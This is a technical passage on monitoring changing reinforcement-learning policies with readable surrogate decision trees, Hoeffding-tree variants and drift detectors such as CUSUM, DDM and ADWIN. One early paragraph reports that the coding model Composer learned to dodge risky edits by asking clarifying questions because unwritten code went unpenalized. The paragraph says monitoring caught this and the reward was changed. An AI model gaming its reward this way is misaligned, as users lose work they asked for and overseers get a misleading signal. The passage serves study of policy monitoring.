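# Monitoring a changing policy with interpretable models that are updated as it changes

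## Policies that keep changing and the models that imitate them

A policy is the rule by which an agent chooses an action in each situation. The agent may be a program that plays a video game, steers a robot or writes software. In most current systems, its policy is a neural network with too many adjustable numbers for anyone to read as a rule. Many policies also keep changing after people have begun to rely on them. One way to monitor a changing policy is to fit a small, readable model to the agent's decisions, update it as new decisions come in, and raise an alarm when the policy appears to have shifted in a way that matters. This approach draws on explainable reinforcement learning, in which researchers build readable models of policies, and on data stream research into how to update a model from examples that arrive one at a time and detect when their source has changed.

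### How training changes a policy

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward. At each step the agent observes a state, takes an action, receives a reward and arrives in a new state. Training adjusts the agent's policy to increase the return, which is the total reward over time. A policy can be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability for each action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual measure of a single choice, the Q-value Q(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. Estimates of the Q-values directly yield a policy, called the greedy policy, that takes the action with the highest estimate in each state.

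The algorithm Q-learning improves the estimates one experience at a time:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here r is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The discount factor γ, a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the learning rate α sets how much of the correction to apply. Suppose an agent values "left" at 10.0 and "right" at 10.1 in some state, tries "left", receives a reward of 1 and reaches a state where the best action has a value of 12. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the value of "left" rises to 10.288. This change of less than 3% switches the greedy choice from "right" to "left".

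Policy gradient methods skip that intermediate step. Vos and Verwer (2024) explain in *Optimizing Interpretable Decision Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* that these methods run the policy, estimate the advantage of each action it took, and make that action more or less probable accordingly.

If the agent kept its Q-values in a table, each update would change one entry. A neural network stores all of them in shared parameters, so a training step on a small batch of states also changes the outputs for other states. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) analyses this effect, which it calls churn. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured churn in agents learning Atari games. For greedy policies, they measured the share of states in which the preferred action switches. In a typical run, a single update switched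 it in about 10% of states. More than 50 practitioners had guessed how many updates a change of that size would take, and their median guess was 1,000. Late in training, when scores had stopped changing, each update still switched the preferred action in about 5% of states.

These figures come from value-based agents on Atari, and the effect shrank sharply when a linear model replaced the deep network, so the figures don't hold for learning agents in general. Still, anyone who monitors a policy during training should expect it to change steadily, with much of the change bringing no improvement.

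A policy may keep changing because its developers have not finished training it, because the agent learns from experience in use, or because the operator replaces it with a new version. The last two can happen together. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the makers of the coding tool Cursor train their model Composer on users' reactions to its work and release a new version as often as every five hours. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made to users' code. At one point the model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it could not be penalized for code it had not written. The team noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward function. They write that without this change, the rate of edits falls sharply.

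### A readable copy

The standard toy problem in this field is the cart-pole, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced upright on top of it. The state consists of four numbers (the cart's position and speed, the pole's angle and the speed at which it turns), and in the simplest version the agent can only push left or right. Vos and Verwer print a decision tree that solves it. The top node tests which way the pole is turning, and the node below tests which way it leans. In both halves of the tree, the cart moves towards the side the pole leans to, even when the pole is already swinging back. The halves presumably differ only in the exact angle at which the push reverses. A reader can check this in a minute, and could also see if a later tree had a different angle in one of its nodes.

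Vos and Verwer trained their tree directly as a policy. A surrogate tree is instead fitted to imitate a neural network. An observer records each state and the action the network chose, then fits a tree that predicts the action from the state. *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) fitted copies of a cart-pole network with 38,531 parameters, using data from 750 episodes of its play. A copy can be very small, as in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (2018), where Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama obtained a tree with one test and two leaves that earned the full reward of 200 on their version of the task.

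How well a surrogate copies is its fidelity. *CDT* (2020), which presents a method for copying agents into cascades of trees, defines fidelity as the accuracy of the copy with respect to the original model, and *ReShap* (2026) reports the same thing as action agreement. Over n recorded states,

fidelity = (number of states where surrogate and policy choose the same action) / n

and the mismatch rate is 1 minus fidelity. Neither number means much without the set of states behind it. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a cart-pole tree tracked its network well on identical recorded states, yet when the tree drove the cart itself it flicked the force back and forth where the network had pushed smoothly. A surrogate used for monitoring never has to drive, so the states that count are those the policy itself visits.

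High fidelity does not guarantee that a surrogate reproduces what makes the policy succeed. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025) reports a surrogate for the game Ms. Pac-Man that agreed with its network 82.9% of the time but played badly, and a tree for the game Road Runner that agreed only 54.7% of the time but outscored the original. In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) suggest measuring the gap between the Q-value of the surrogate's action and that of the best action in the same state. Disagreements then count more when the surrogate's action is much worse, and not at all when the two actions are equally good.

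Most surrogates in this literature are portraits of a finished policy. Bastani and colleagues assume outright that the policy and its Q-values do not vary over time. When they do vary, the observer can refit from scratch every so often or update the surrogate with each new decision. For some kinds of explanation updating is easy. *iSAGE* (2023) maintains a score for each input feature's contribution to a model's accuracy by mixing a little of the newest evidence into the old score:

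new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × latest contribution

When a score is a running average, old evidence fades and the score follows the model as it changes. A decision tree does not change so gradually. Vos and Verwer point out that changing a single node can alter many predictions at once, and their algorithm relearns the whole tree at every iteration from 10,000 steps of experience. Hoeffding trees offer a way to avoid this relearning, because they grow from a stream of data and add a split only when the evidence for it is clear.

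A frozen surrogate is a fixed reference, so the mismatch rate stays high after the policy moves away from it, but the surrogate no longer describes the policy that is running. Updating the surrogate keeps its description current, but the mismatch rate then rises only for a while after a change and falls again as the surrogate learns the new behavior. An observer who wants both a fixed reference and a current description has to keep two copies, one frozen and one updated.

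### Drift, and three reasons for a rising mismatch

In research on data streams, concept drift is a change in the source of the data. Khan and Sadaoui (2026), in *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection*, define it as a difference in the joint distribution of inputs X and labels y between two times, P_t(X, y) ≠ P_{t+w}(X, y). When the stream consists of an agent's decisions, X is the state and y is the action the policy chose. Real drift, a change in P(y | X), then means that the policy responds differently to the same state. Virtual drift, a change in P(X) alone, means that the agent is encountering different states but its policy has not changed. Khan and Sadaoui give the example of a weather model trained on autumn data that begins to receive winter data. With agents, the two kinds of drift often occur together, because an agent's actions help determine which states it encounters next.

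Drift also differs in its course over time. The examples in the right-hand column apply the usual four forms to policies.

| Form | What happens | What it could be in a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden | A new pattern replaces the old one at a single moment | An operator installs a new version for everyone |
| Gradual | Old and new patterns occur side by side, the new one more and more often | An operator sends a growing share of users to the new version |
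| Incremental | The pattern passes through intermediate stages | Training continues in small steps |
| Recurring | An earlier pattern returns | A game-playing agent goes back to a strategy it had dropped |

Papers do not always distinguish gradual drift from incremental drift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) defines gradual drift as a change in the proportions of two patterns that themselves stay the same, and incremental drift as a change in the pattern itself. One-off outliers and noise do not count as drift.

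The mismatch rate can rise because the policy changed, because the inputs changed, or because the surrogate has not finished learning, so a rise alone does not show that the policy has changed. A tree copies the policy well where it had many examples and poorly where it had few, so an agent that enters unfamiliar states will disagree with its surrogate more often even if the policy is the same. *STUDD* (Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues, 2021) uses this effect to detect drift in the data. It trains an imitator of a model, leaves both unchanged, and treats growing disagreement between them as a sign that the data have drifted.

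A surrogate makes many errors early in its learning, and an alarm based on those errors fluctuates with them. Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle (2026), in *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?*, call the learner an observational instrument and show how much the choice of learner matters. They ran the same drift detector on the same artificial stream and changed only the model whose errors it monitored. False alarms came on average 238,456 examples apart with naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, and 1,408 apart with a Hoeffding tree.

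An observer who can query the policy can distinguish most of these cases by periodically testing it on the same fixed set of states. If a deterministic policy chooses a different action in the same state, the policy has changed, regardless of any change in the surrogate or the environment. Schaul and colleagues measured churn similarly, by comparing successive versions of a network on the same batches of states. An observer who can only watch the policy, as with an opponent in a game, has to distinguish the causes using only the behaviour they observe.

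### Late alarms, false alarms and changes that matter

A drift detector reads a stream of numbers, such as a 1 for each mismatch and a 0 for each agreement, and signals when their distribution seems to have changed. Detection delay is the number of decisions or episodes between the real change and the alarm. A false alarm is a signal given when nothing relevant has changed. Measuring either requires knowing when the change happened and how long afterwards an alarm still counts as detecting it. Iovine and colleagues therefore set a window after each known drift. They count the first alarm inside the window as a true detection, further alarms inside it as repeats, and any alarm outside it as false. The time of the drift is known for artificial streams, but for a deployed agent it is often unknown unless the operator keeps a log of releases.

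Even a correct alarm may not matter, because a statistically detectable change is not always meaningful. Bastani and colleagues construct a corridor in which one policy has a much lower rate of mismatches with the reference policy than another, but earns far less reward. In a version with ten-step runs, the reference policy walks left and leaves by an exit just before the left end, for a reward of 30. A policy that always walks left agrees with it at every step except the one where it misses the exit, and it earns nothing. A policy that always walks right disagrees at nine of the ten steps but reaches a different reward, less than one point below the best.

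Longer observation makes the problem worse in one respect, because it can reveal frequent, harmless changes long before rare, dangerous ones. Suppose a surrogate normally disagrees with its policy in 5% of decisions, and that the decisions are independent. If the policy starts choosing differently between equally good moves often enough to raise the rate to 6%, the increase reaches three standard errors after about 4,300 decisions. If the policy instead changes one dangerous choice that comes up once in 10,000 decisions, detecting the change with the same certainty takes about 43 million decisions.

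*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) presents a test that raises an alarm only when there is evidence that the model's expected loss has risen by more than a set tolerance. The user chooses the tolerance and the loss, such as the error rate. The test treats all other shifts as benign. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) has the same aim.

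Choosing the loss is the hard part for a policy. The lost Q-value that Mern and colleagues use is an obvious candidate, and it would rank the two policies in the corridor correctly. But Q-values estimate a particular reward. When Composer learned to ask questions instead of making risky edits, its reward function did not penalize this, so a monitor that weighted disagreements by that reward would probably have classified the new habit as harmless. Someone has to decide, independently of the reward, which choices matter.

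Anyone monitoring a changing policy therefore has to establish whether the policy, its inputs, or the surrogate is changing. They also have to choose what to update, what to keep fixed as a reference, and which metric triggers an alarm. They need to know how late the alarm comes and how often it is false.

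## Hoeffding trees: growing a readable model from a stream

A conventional decision-tree algorithm has all its examples in storage when it picks a test for a node. An observer of a running policy never has all the examples, because the agent keeps making decisions, so the observer needs a rule for when the evidence is strong enough to add a test. *Mining High-Speed Data Streams* (Domingos and Hulten, 2000) gave the rule that most later stream trees build on. Its algorithm, the Hoeffding tree, processes each example once and then discards it. The algorithm turns a leaf into a test node only when a statistical bound indicates that the best test so far would still be the best after infinitely many examples.

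### From counters to a split

The tree begins as a single leaf, which predicts the most common class so far (for an agent, the most common action). Each leaf keeps a counter n_ijk for every combination of feature i, feature value j and class k, and each example that reaches the leaf adds one to the matching counters. With d features, v values per feature and c classes, a leaf needs about d × v × c counters, no matter how many examples reach it. For numeric features, such as the angle of a pole, the tree uses tests like "angle below 0.02", and current software summarizes their values with histograms or bell curves.

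From these counters the algorithm calculates how well each candidate test would separate the actions. The usual measure is information gain, which rests on entropy:

H = − Σ p_k log₂ p_k

Here p_k is the fraction of examples at the leaf with action k. Entropy is 0 if the agent always takes the same action there, and 1 if it takes two actions equally often. The information gain of a test is the entropy at the leaf minus the average entropy of the branches, weighted by each branch's share of the examples.

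In a made-up example, a leaf has received 200 decisions from a cart-pole agent, 100 pushes to the left and 100 to the right, so its entropy is 1. The pole leans left in half of these states. The agent pushes left in 90 of those 100 states and right in 90 of the other 100. Splitting the leaf on the direction of the lean would give two branches, each with an entropy of 0.469, for a gain of 0.531. Splitting it on the direction in which the pole is turning would divide the pushes 80 to 20 in each branch, for a gain of 0.278. The difference between the two gains is 0.253.

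That lead could be luck. The Hoeffding bound limits how much luck can contribute. Given n independent observations of a quantity whose possible values span a range R, the true mean is, with probability 1 − δ, no more than ε below the observed mean, where

ε = √( R² ln(1/δ) / 2n )

The algorithm splits the leaf if the best test leads the second best by more than ε. For information gain, R is log₂ c, which is 1 for two actions. Domingos and Hulten set δ to 10⁻⁷, and with n = 200 this gives ε = 0.201. The lead of 0.253 exceeds this, so the leaf becomes a test on the lean. Its two leaves start with empty counters, and later examples pass down to one or the other. "No split" is also a candidate, so a leaf where no test helps enough remains a leaf. To save time, the program recalculates the gains only after every 200 new examples at a leaf.

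### How long a leaf has to wait

Solving the formula for n gives the number of examples that settle a given lead:

n = R² ln(1/δ) / 2ε²

With δ = 10⁻⁷ the logarithm is about 16.1. The table also shows how many decisions the agent must make in total if only 5% of them reach the leaf.

| Lead of the best test | Examples at the leaf, 2 actions | Decisions in total, 2 actions | Decisions in total, 16 actions |
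|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 800 | 16,000 | 260,000 |
| 0.05 | 3,200 | 64,000 | 1.0 million |
| 0.02 | 20,000 | 400,000 | 6.4 million |

Halving the lead quadruples the wait. The wait also grows with R², and R grows with the number of actions (16 actions give R = 4). These waits are long for a policy in training, which may be updated many times before a single leaf has enough examples to split.

Reducing the risk of a wrong choice, by contrast, takes relatively few extra examples. In an example by Domingos and Hulten, where the lead is a tenth of the range, 380 examples bring the risk down to one in a thousand, and another 345 bring it down to one in a million. (Their figures fit a slightly more cautious, two-sided version of the formula.) They also extend the analysis from single nodes to a whole tree by comparing the Hoeffding tree with the tree a conventional learner would grow from infinitely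 many examples. At each level, an example's paths through the two trees diverge with a probability of at most δ. If the example has a probability p of ending in a leaf at each level it reaches, its path has an average length of 1/p, so the paths diverge with an expected probability of at most δ/p. With δ at one in a million and p at 0.01%, this bound is 1%.

In practice a leaf rarely needs 20,000 examples before it splits, because the program has a rule for ties. When two tests are almost equally good, choosing between them matters little, so the program splits on the current leader once ε falls below a threshold τ. Domingos and Hulten set τ to 0.05. With two actions, ε falls below that after about 3,200 examples, and any smaller lead then counts as a tie. On one of their artificial streams, the tree grown without this rule had only 65 nodes and an accuracy of 72.9%, compared with about 8,000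 nodes and 86.9% with the rule. Most of the structure in a tree grown with these settings therefore depends on the tie rule, and when the program splits on a tie, the bound doesn't assure that it chose the best test.

Those 8,000 nodes also show that a Hoeffding tree is not automatically readable. The artificial streams came from random decision trees with between 2,200 and 61,000 leaves. After 20 million examples the program had grown about 9,000 nodes, whatever the size of the tree that generated the data, and a run of 160 million examples ended with 21,900 leaves. This suited the goal at the time, which was accuracy on more data than fits in memory. The batch learner C4.5, which could hold only 100,000 examples in the same 40 MB, averaged 76.5% accuracy, against 88.7% for the Hoeffding tree. An observer who wants a tree that a person can check in a minute has to limit its depth or number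 of leaves and accept lower fidelity.

### Revising old splits

Domingos and Hulten assumed a source that does not change, and their tree never revises a split or discards old counts. Suppose a leaf has received 10,000 decisions, 9,000 of them "left", and the policy switches to "right" in all of these states. The leaf goes on predicting "left" until 8,000 new decisions have arrived. If it receives 5% of the agent's decisions, the agent has to make 160,000 decisions before that happens. A split can shorten the delay, because the new leaves start without counts from the old policy. *An Eager Splitting Strategy for Online Decision Trees in Ensembles* (Manapragada, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) suggests that this is a major reason why plain Hoeffding trees cope with drift better than one would expect from their design.

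Later algorithms change the rule for splitting a leaf, the treatment of old splits, or both.

| Tree | A leaf splits when | An old split gives way when |
|---|---|---|
| Hoeffding tree | the best test leads the second best by more than ε, or the two tie | never |
| CVFDT | as above | another test takes the lead, and a subtree grown from it proves more accurate |
| Hoeffding Adaptive Tree | as above | a drift detector signals a change in the errors, and a new subtree proves more accurate |
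| Extremely Fast Decision Tree (EFDT) | the best test beats no split by more than ε | another test leads the present one by more than ε |
| Extremely Fast Hoeffding Adaptive Tree (EFHAT) | as in EFDT | as in the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree |
| HLAST | as in the Hoeffding tree, or when a detector at the leaf signals a change | never |
| EFLAST | as in EFDT, or when a detector at the leaf signals a change | as in EFDT |

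*Extremely Fast Decision Tree* (Manapragada, Webb and Salehi, 2018) presents EFDT, which accepts a useful test early and corrects it later. In a small example from the paper on ensembles, two features jointly determine the class, and both are informative. EFDT makes its first split after 8 or 9 examples and has the correct tree after 12 or 13. The plain Hoeffding tree makes its first split after about 69, because it must first establish which feature is better. If the source does not change and no two tests are exactly equal, EFDT converges to the tree that a conventional learner would grow from infinite data. The Hoeffding tree does not have this property, because it never corrects its mistakes, and they become more numerous as the tree grows.

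When EFDT corrects a split by replacing its test, however, it deletes everything below that split. The counters near the root hold the most evidence from before a drift, so the top of the tree is the last part to change. Manapragada and colleagues point out in the ensemble paper that the branches below have often adapted by then, so deleting them makes the predictions worse until new branches have grown.

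The Hoeffding Adaptive Tree avoids some of this damage. It attaches ADWIN, a drift detector that compares recent errors with older ones, to the nodes of the tree. When ADWIN detects a change, the tree starts growing a second subtree in the background, which replaces the old one only if it is more accurate. Manapragada, Salehi and Webb, in *Extremely Fast Hoeffding Adaptive Tree* (2022), tried to combine this mechanism with the early splits of EFDT. They found that EFDT's revisions caused false alarms in the drift detector, and the tree lost working parts as a result. They kept the early splits, removed the revisions, and report that the result outperformed the Hoeffding Adaptive Tree on 19 real data streams, both with and without drift.

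The newest designs date from August 2026. In *Hoeffding adaptive splitting trees for data stream classification with concept drift*, Assis, Barddal and Enembreck (2026) extend their earlier tree, LAST, in which a leaf splits only when its change detector detects a change. The detector tracks either the leaf's errors or how mixed its classes are. The new trees, HLAST and EFLAST, add back the periodic Hoeffding tests. All the experiments used forests of 100 trees, on 13 real and 24 artificial streams. On the real streams, HLAST scored higher than the plain Hoeffding tree in 63% of comparisons when the detector tracked errors and 75% when it tracked class mix, compared with 38% and 42% for LAST. The gains reached 16 percentage points on streams with many classes, but were close to zero on streams with two classes and on the artificial streams.

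Nobody can read a forest of 100 trees, so the ranking may well be different for a surrogate. LAST did badly in forests because its trees were too similar, which does not matter for a single tree. Assis and colleagues report that in earlier work a single LAST tree outperformed Hoeffding-based trees. LAST trees are also far smaller: within one type of forest, they averaged 41 nodes with the first kind of detector and 10 with the second, compared with 684 for plain Hoeffding trees and more than 1,000 for HLAST. Sizes inside a forest do not carry over directly to a single tree, but an observer could print and check a tree of 10 to 40 nodes.

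### Faults in the guarantee

Nearly all of these trees rely on the Hoeffding bound under conditions where it does not hold. One problem is that Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent observations. Information gain is a non-linear function of the counts at a node, although Domingos and Hulten assumed it could be treated as such an average. For example, a worthless test has a true gain of zero, but its gain in a finite sample is never negative and is usually slightly positive, so the errors do not cancel out as they would in an average. The Gini index, another common measure, has the same problem.

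According to Tatti (2026), *Approximating splits for decision trees quickly in sparse data streams*, Rutkowski and colleagues pointed out that the original bound rests on incorrect assumptions, which leaves it as a heuristic. They proposed a more conservative bound based on McDiarmid's inequality, which applies to any function of independent observations if changing one observation can change the result by only a limited amount. Other researchers kept Hoeffding's inequality and replaced information gain with a linear measure such as the error rate.

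Both corrections still require independent examples. An agent's successive decisions are far from independent, because each state arises from the one before. A hundred consecutive frames of a balanced pole contain much less information than a hundred states from separate episodes, but the formula gives both the same weight. For data on disk, Domingos and Hulten recommend putting the examples in random order. An observer of a live policy can shuffle only a buffer of recent decisions.

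The algorithm's stopping rule is also flawed. The bound holds for a sample size fixed in advance, but the algorithm checks the evidence repeatedly and splits the first time the lead looks large enough, so every check adds another chance of splitting on a lead that arose by luck. Amoukou, Mishra and Veloso (2026) argue in *Correcting Split Selection in Online Decision Trees via Anytime-Valid Inference* that all the earlier corrections overlooked this, and that the probability of a false split can rise to one.

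The harm from repeated checking depends on δ. A leaf that receives a million examples and checks after every 200 makes 5,000 checks. If each check carried a risk of at most 10⁻⁷, the strict setting that Domingos and Hulten used for δ, the total risk would be at most 0.05%. With δ = 0.05, the sum of the risks reaches 100% after 20 checks. At the strict setting, repeated checking by itself does little harm within any realistic time, and correlated decisions and the tie rule are probably the greater danger.

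### Betting on a split

Amoukou and colleagues replace the comparison between two tests with a comparison between two predictors. The incumbent is the leaf as it stands, which predicts the shares of the actions it has received so far. The challenger is the same leaf divided by a candidate test, with separate shares for each half. The challenger runs in the background and has no effect on the tree's output. For each new example, both predict before the program reveals the true class, and the program records the difference in their losses:

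Δ_t = loss of incumbent − loss of challenger

The losses lie between 0 and 1, so Δ_t lies between −1 and 1. It is positive when the challenger did better.

Imagine a gambler who starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on the challenger at every example. Before the example arrives, the gambler chooses a stake β_t between 0 and 1 as a share of the current wealth. The wealth then changes to

W_t = W_{t−1} × (1 + β_t Δ_t)

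If the challenger has no advantage, the expected value of Δ_t is zero or less at every step, so no choice of stakes makes the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is then at most α. The tree adopts the split when the wealth reaches 1/α.

For α = 0.001 the threshold is 1,000. If the gambler always stakes half the wealth and the challenger's loss is lower by 0.1 on every example, the wealth grows by 5% per example and passes 1,000 after 142 examples. If the challenger's loss is instead alternately 0.1 lower and 0.1 higher, each pair of examples multiplies the wealth by 1.05 × 0.95 = 0.9975, so the wealth slowly shrinks. Nobody knows the best stake in advance, so the program runs 100 fixed stakes in parallel and averages their wealth.

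Statisticians call such a test anytime-valid because its error rate holds however often one checks the result and whenever one stops. The examples don't need to be independent, since the condition concerns only the expected advantage at each step given all earlier steps. The test also uses the loss differences directly, so it doesn't have to treat a non-linear gain as an average.

A growing tree runs many such tests, and the guarantee has to cover all of them together. Amoukou and colleagues divide a total α among the tests, with smaller shares for deeper and later nodes. With a total of 0.05 and ten candidates per leaf, a test at the root needs a wealth of about 890, and one at the tenth node on the fifth level below the root needs about 3.2 million. The time to reach a threshold depends on the threshold's logarithm, so the second test takes only roughly twice as long as the first.

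They also prove that a split with a lasting advantage does get adopted. If the expected advantage stays at Δ or above, the test ends after a number of examples of order log(1/α)/Δ², so here too, halving the advantage quadruples the wait. The proof adds a penalty for stale history, which matters when a policy changes. A challenger that was useless for a long time before the change may have lost much of the gambler's wealth, and it has to win this back before it can be adopted. The paper describes a variant that reserves part of the capital for later starting points, which reduces the penalty to a logarithmic term, but the trees in the experiments don't use it.

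The new guarantee is narrower than the old one was meant to be. It covers whether a split is better than no split, but not whether the tree has found the best test. In the version with bets, it is also limited to the challenger having had an advantage at some point, and that advantage may be gone by the time the tree adopts the split. A second version tests the average advantage so far. It is more cautious, splits later and predicted somewhat less well. Neither version removes outdated splits, so the old tests remain in the tree after the policy changes.

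### The new test in practice

To see whether the old test causes visible harm, Amoukou and colleagues generated data from a fixed random tree with at most 8 leaves and measured each learner's accuracy on 200,000 separate examples during training. Although the source never changed, the Hoeffding tree's accuracy dropped abruptly several times, and it made many more splits than the source had. The trees with the new tests improved steadily and stopped at 8 leaves. With very large amounts of data, the Hoeffding tree ended slightly ahead, since even poorly chosen splits help once every leaf has plenty of examples.

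The experiment does not show which fault caused the surplus splits. The Hoeffding tree ran with its software library's default settings. If those include a tie rule like the original one, that rule probably caused more of the surplus splits than repeated checking did.

A broader comparison used 12 data streams, six for predicting classes and six for predicting numbers, with ten runs on each. The new tree did better than the Hoeffding tree on most of them. The main exception was a data set on the age of abalone. Forests of the new trees performed best overall and had the smallest trees on average, but a single new tree tended to grow deeper than a single Hoeffding tree. According to the paper, this is because a tree on its own has to capture all the variety in the stream. The "substantially smaller trees" in the abstract are therefore mostly a benefit for forests, and an observer who wants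 one readable surrogate should not count on getting a smaller tree.

Updates also take longer, because every candidate split needs its own background predictor and its own bets. On one artificial stream with gradual drift, an update took 5.2 milliseconds on average instead of 0.07, about 70 times as long. On a stream of network traffic the two trees were almost equally fast, and on the slower of the real streams an update took around 20 milliseconds. That is fast enough for an agent that acts a few times a second. A training run can generate thousands of decisions a second, so the observer would have to work from a sample of them.

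### Changes in the tree and changes in the policy

All these guarantees, including the repaired one, concern the choice of splits, and none limits how often the tree changes while the policy stays the same. A surrogate that is still learning a fixed policy keeps adding correct splits. In the run of 160 million examples, the tree kept growing even though the source never changed. An observer who treated each new node as a sign of new behavior would raise a false alarm every time the tree grew in this way.

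Errors can be misread in the same way. In the experiment with the fixed source, the Hoeffding tree's accuracy fell several times for reasons internal to the tree. When the tree is a surrogate, such a fall appears as a jump in the mismatch rate. Such falls may partly explain why Iovine and colleagues got such frequent false alarms from a drift detector that monitored a Hoeffding tree's errors.

Revisions are harder still to interpret, because a revised tree can look completely different from the old one and still choose the same actions. For example, a cart-pole tree that tests which way the pole leans and then which way it turns can push the same way in every state as a tree that runs those tests in the opposite order. Domingos and Hulten define intensional disagreement as the probability that an example takes a different path through two trees, and extensional disagreement as the probability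 that the trees predict different classes. The two cart-pole trees have an intensional disagreement of 100% and an extensional disagreement of zero. An observer can check whether an update has changed the description of the policy in substance by running the old and new trees on a fixed set of states and counting the differing actions. The count describes only the surrogate, so the observer has to confirm a difference by testing the policy itself.

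Anytime-valid tests can also test directly whether the policy has changed, if the bets concern a frozen surrogate. Suppose the surrogate's normal mismatch rate is 5% and the observer tolerates up to 6%. The gambler now bets that mismatches occur more than 6% of the time, so Δ_t is 0.94 for a mismatch and −0.06 for an agreement. As long as the probability of a mismatch never exceeds 6%, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%. If the rate rises to 20%, a gambler with the ideal stake reaches 1,000 after about 60 decisions, and if it rises to 8%, after about 2,100. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test of this kind for harmful shifts in deployed models.

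That guarantee holds only if the mismatch probability is at most 6% at every decision, given all earlier ones. Mismatches tend to come in clusters, and an agent that spends a few seconds in states where the surrogate is poor can exceed the limit for that time without any change in its policy. Betting once per episode, on the share of mismatches in the whole episode, largely avoids this problem if each episode starts afresh, but the delay is then measured in episodes instead of decisions.

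## Drift detectors: the trade between delay and false alarms

If a surrogate normally disagrees with its policy on 5% of decisions, a batch of 100 decisions contains five disagreements on average, but about one batch in 16 contains nine or more by chance. A drift detector needs a rule for when such an excess is too large to attribute to chance. Requiring a larger excess reduces false alarms but delays the detection of real drift.

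*A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* (2026) sorts the best-known detectors by their approach. The Page-Hinkley test adds up evidence over time and compares the total with a threshold. The Drift Detection Method puts confidence limits around an error rate, as factories do with control charts. ADWIN compares recent data with older data. The paper also points out that monitoring a model's errors is impractical when the correct answers arrive long after the predictions. A surrogate doesn't have this problem, because its correct answer is the policy's action, which the observer sees at once.

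The examples below assume a frozen surrogate with a normal mismatch rate of 5% and, until the discussion of clusters, independent decisions.

### The Page-Hinkley test

The Page-Hinkley test keeps a running total, to which each decision adds

x_t − x̄_t − a

Here x_t is 1 for a mismatch and 0 for an agreement, and x̄_t is the average of all values so far. The allowance a is the rise the observer is willing to ignore. The test raises an alarm when the total is more than a threshold h above its lowest value so far.

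With an allowance of 0.05, each mismatch adds about 0.90 to the total and each agreement subtracts about 0.10. At the normal mismatch rate, the total falls by 0.05 per decision on average, so it keeps reaching new lows. If the rate rises to 20%, the total climbs by 0.10 per decision on average and passes a threshold of 10 after about 100 decisions. If the rate rises only to 10%, the total has no upward trend, and an alarm would happen only by chance. A smaller allowance would catch this change, but random runs of mismatches would then also push the total higher, so the threshold would have to rise too to prevent more false alarms.

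If the mismatch rate rises slowly, the running average rises with it and hides part of the increase.

The Page-Hinkley test is a variant of the cumulative sum procedure, CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. CUSUM weighs each decision by how much more probable it is after the change than before. For a rise from 5% to 20%, a mismatch adds ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39, and an agreement adds ln(0.80/0.95) = −0.17. The sum never falls below zero:

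S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + score of decision t)

The detector raises an alarm when S_t reaches a threshold b. According to *Sequential change-point detection* (2022), the average time between false alarms grows exponentially with b, while the average delay grows only in proportion to b. Doubling the threshold therefore roughly doubles the delay but squares the time between false alarms. A threshold of ln(1,000,000), or 13.8, is enough to limit false alarms to about one per million decisions.

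These weights are right only for the change the observer had in mind. With the weights for a rise to 20%, the sum trends upward only if the new rate is above 11%. A rise to 10% would go unnoticed for a very long time, as it would with the Page-Hinkley settings above.

### The Drift Detection Method

The Drift Detection Method, or DDM, needs no assumption about the size of the change. Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*, treat the errors of a model as coin flips. After i decisions with an error rate of p_i, the standard deviation of that rate is

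s_i = √( p_i (1 − p_i) / i )

The program stores the values p_min and s_min from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest. It gives a warning when p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2 s_min, and an alarm when it reaches p_min + 3 s_min. After an alarm, the program trains a new model on the examples that have arrived since the warning. If the error rate falls back before it reaches the alarm level, the program treats the warning as false. An observer of a policy can use the warning to choose which decisions to fit the next surrogate to.

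The error rate p_i covers all decisions since the last alarm, so DDM detects a change more slowly the longer the policy has been stable. If the mismatch rate jumps from 5% to 20% after 10,000 decisions, p_i takes about 300 more decisions to reach the alarm level. With 100,000 decisions before the jump, it takes about 930, and with a million, about 2,900.

A run of matches at the start causes the opposite problem, false alarms. The coin-flip approximation needs more than 30 examples, so a program might start checking after 30 decisions. At a mismatch rate of 5%, there is a 21% chance that those 30 decisions contain no mismatches. Then p_min and s_min are both zero, and the next mismatch sets off an alarm. Because DDM resets after each alarm, this can happen repeatedly.

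Gama and colleagues judged their method, DDM, mainly by how well the retrained model predicted. With DDM, a decision tree had an error rate of 10.4% on the last day of price data from an Australian electricity market, compared with 18.7% when it learned from all the earlier data. They also ran DDM on census data from a single point in time, which should contain no drift, and it gave no alarm.

### ADWIN

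Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, presented ADWIN, which keeps a window of recent values and adjusts its length automatically. After each new value, the algorithm tries the possible cuts of the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁. If the averages of the two parts differ by at least ε_cut for any cut, ADWIN drops values from the old end until no cut shows such a difference. An alarm is simply a shortening of the window. The threshold is

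ε_cut = √( ln(4n/δ) / 2m ), with 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁ and n = n₀ + n₁

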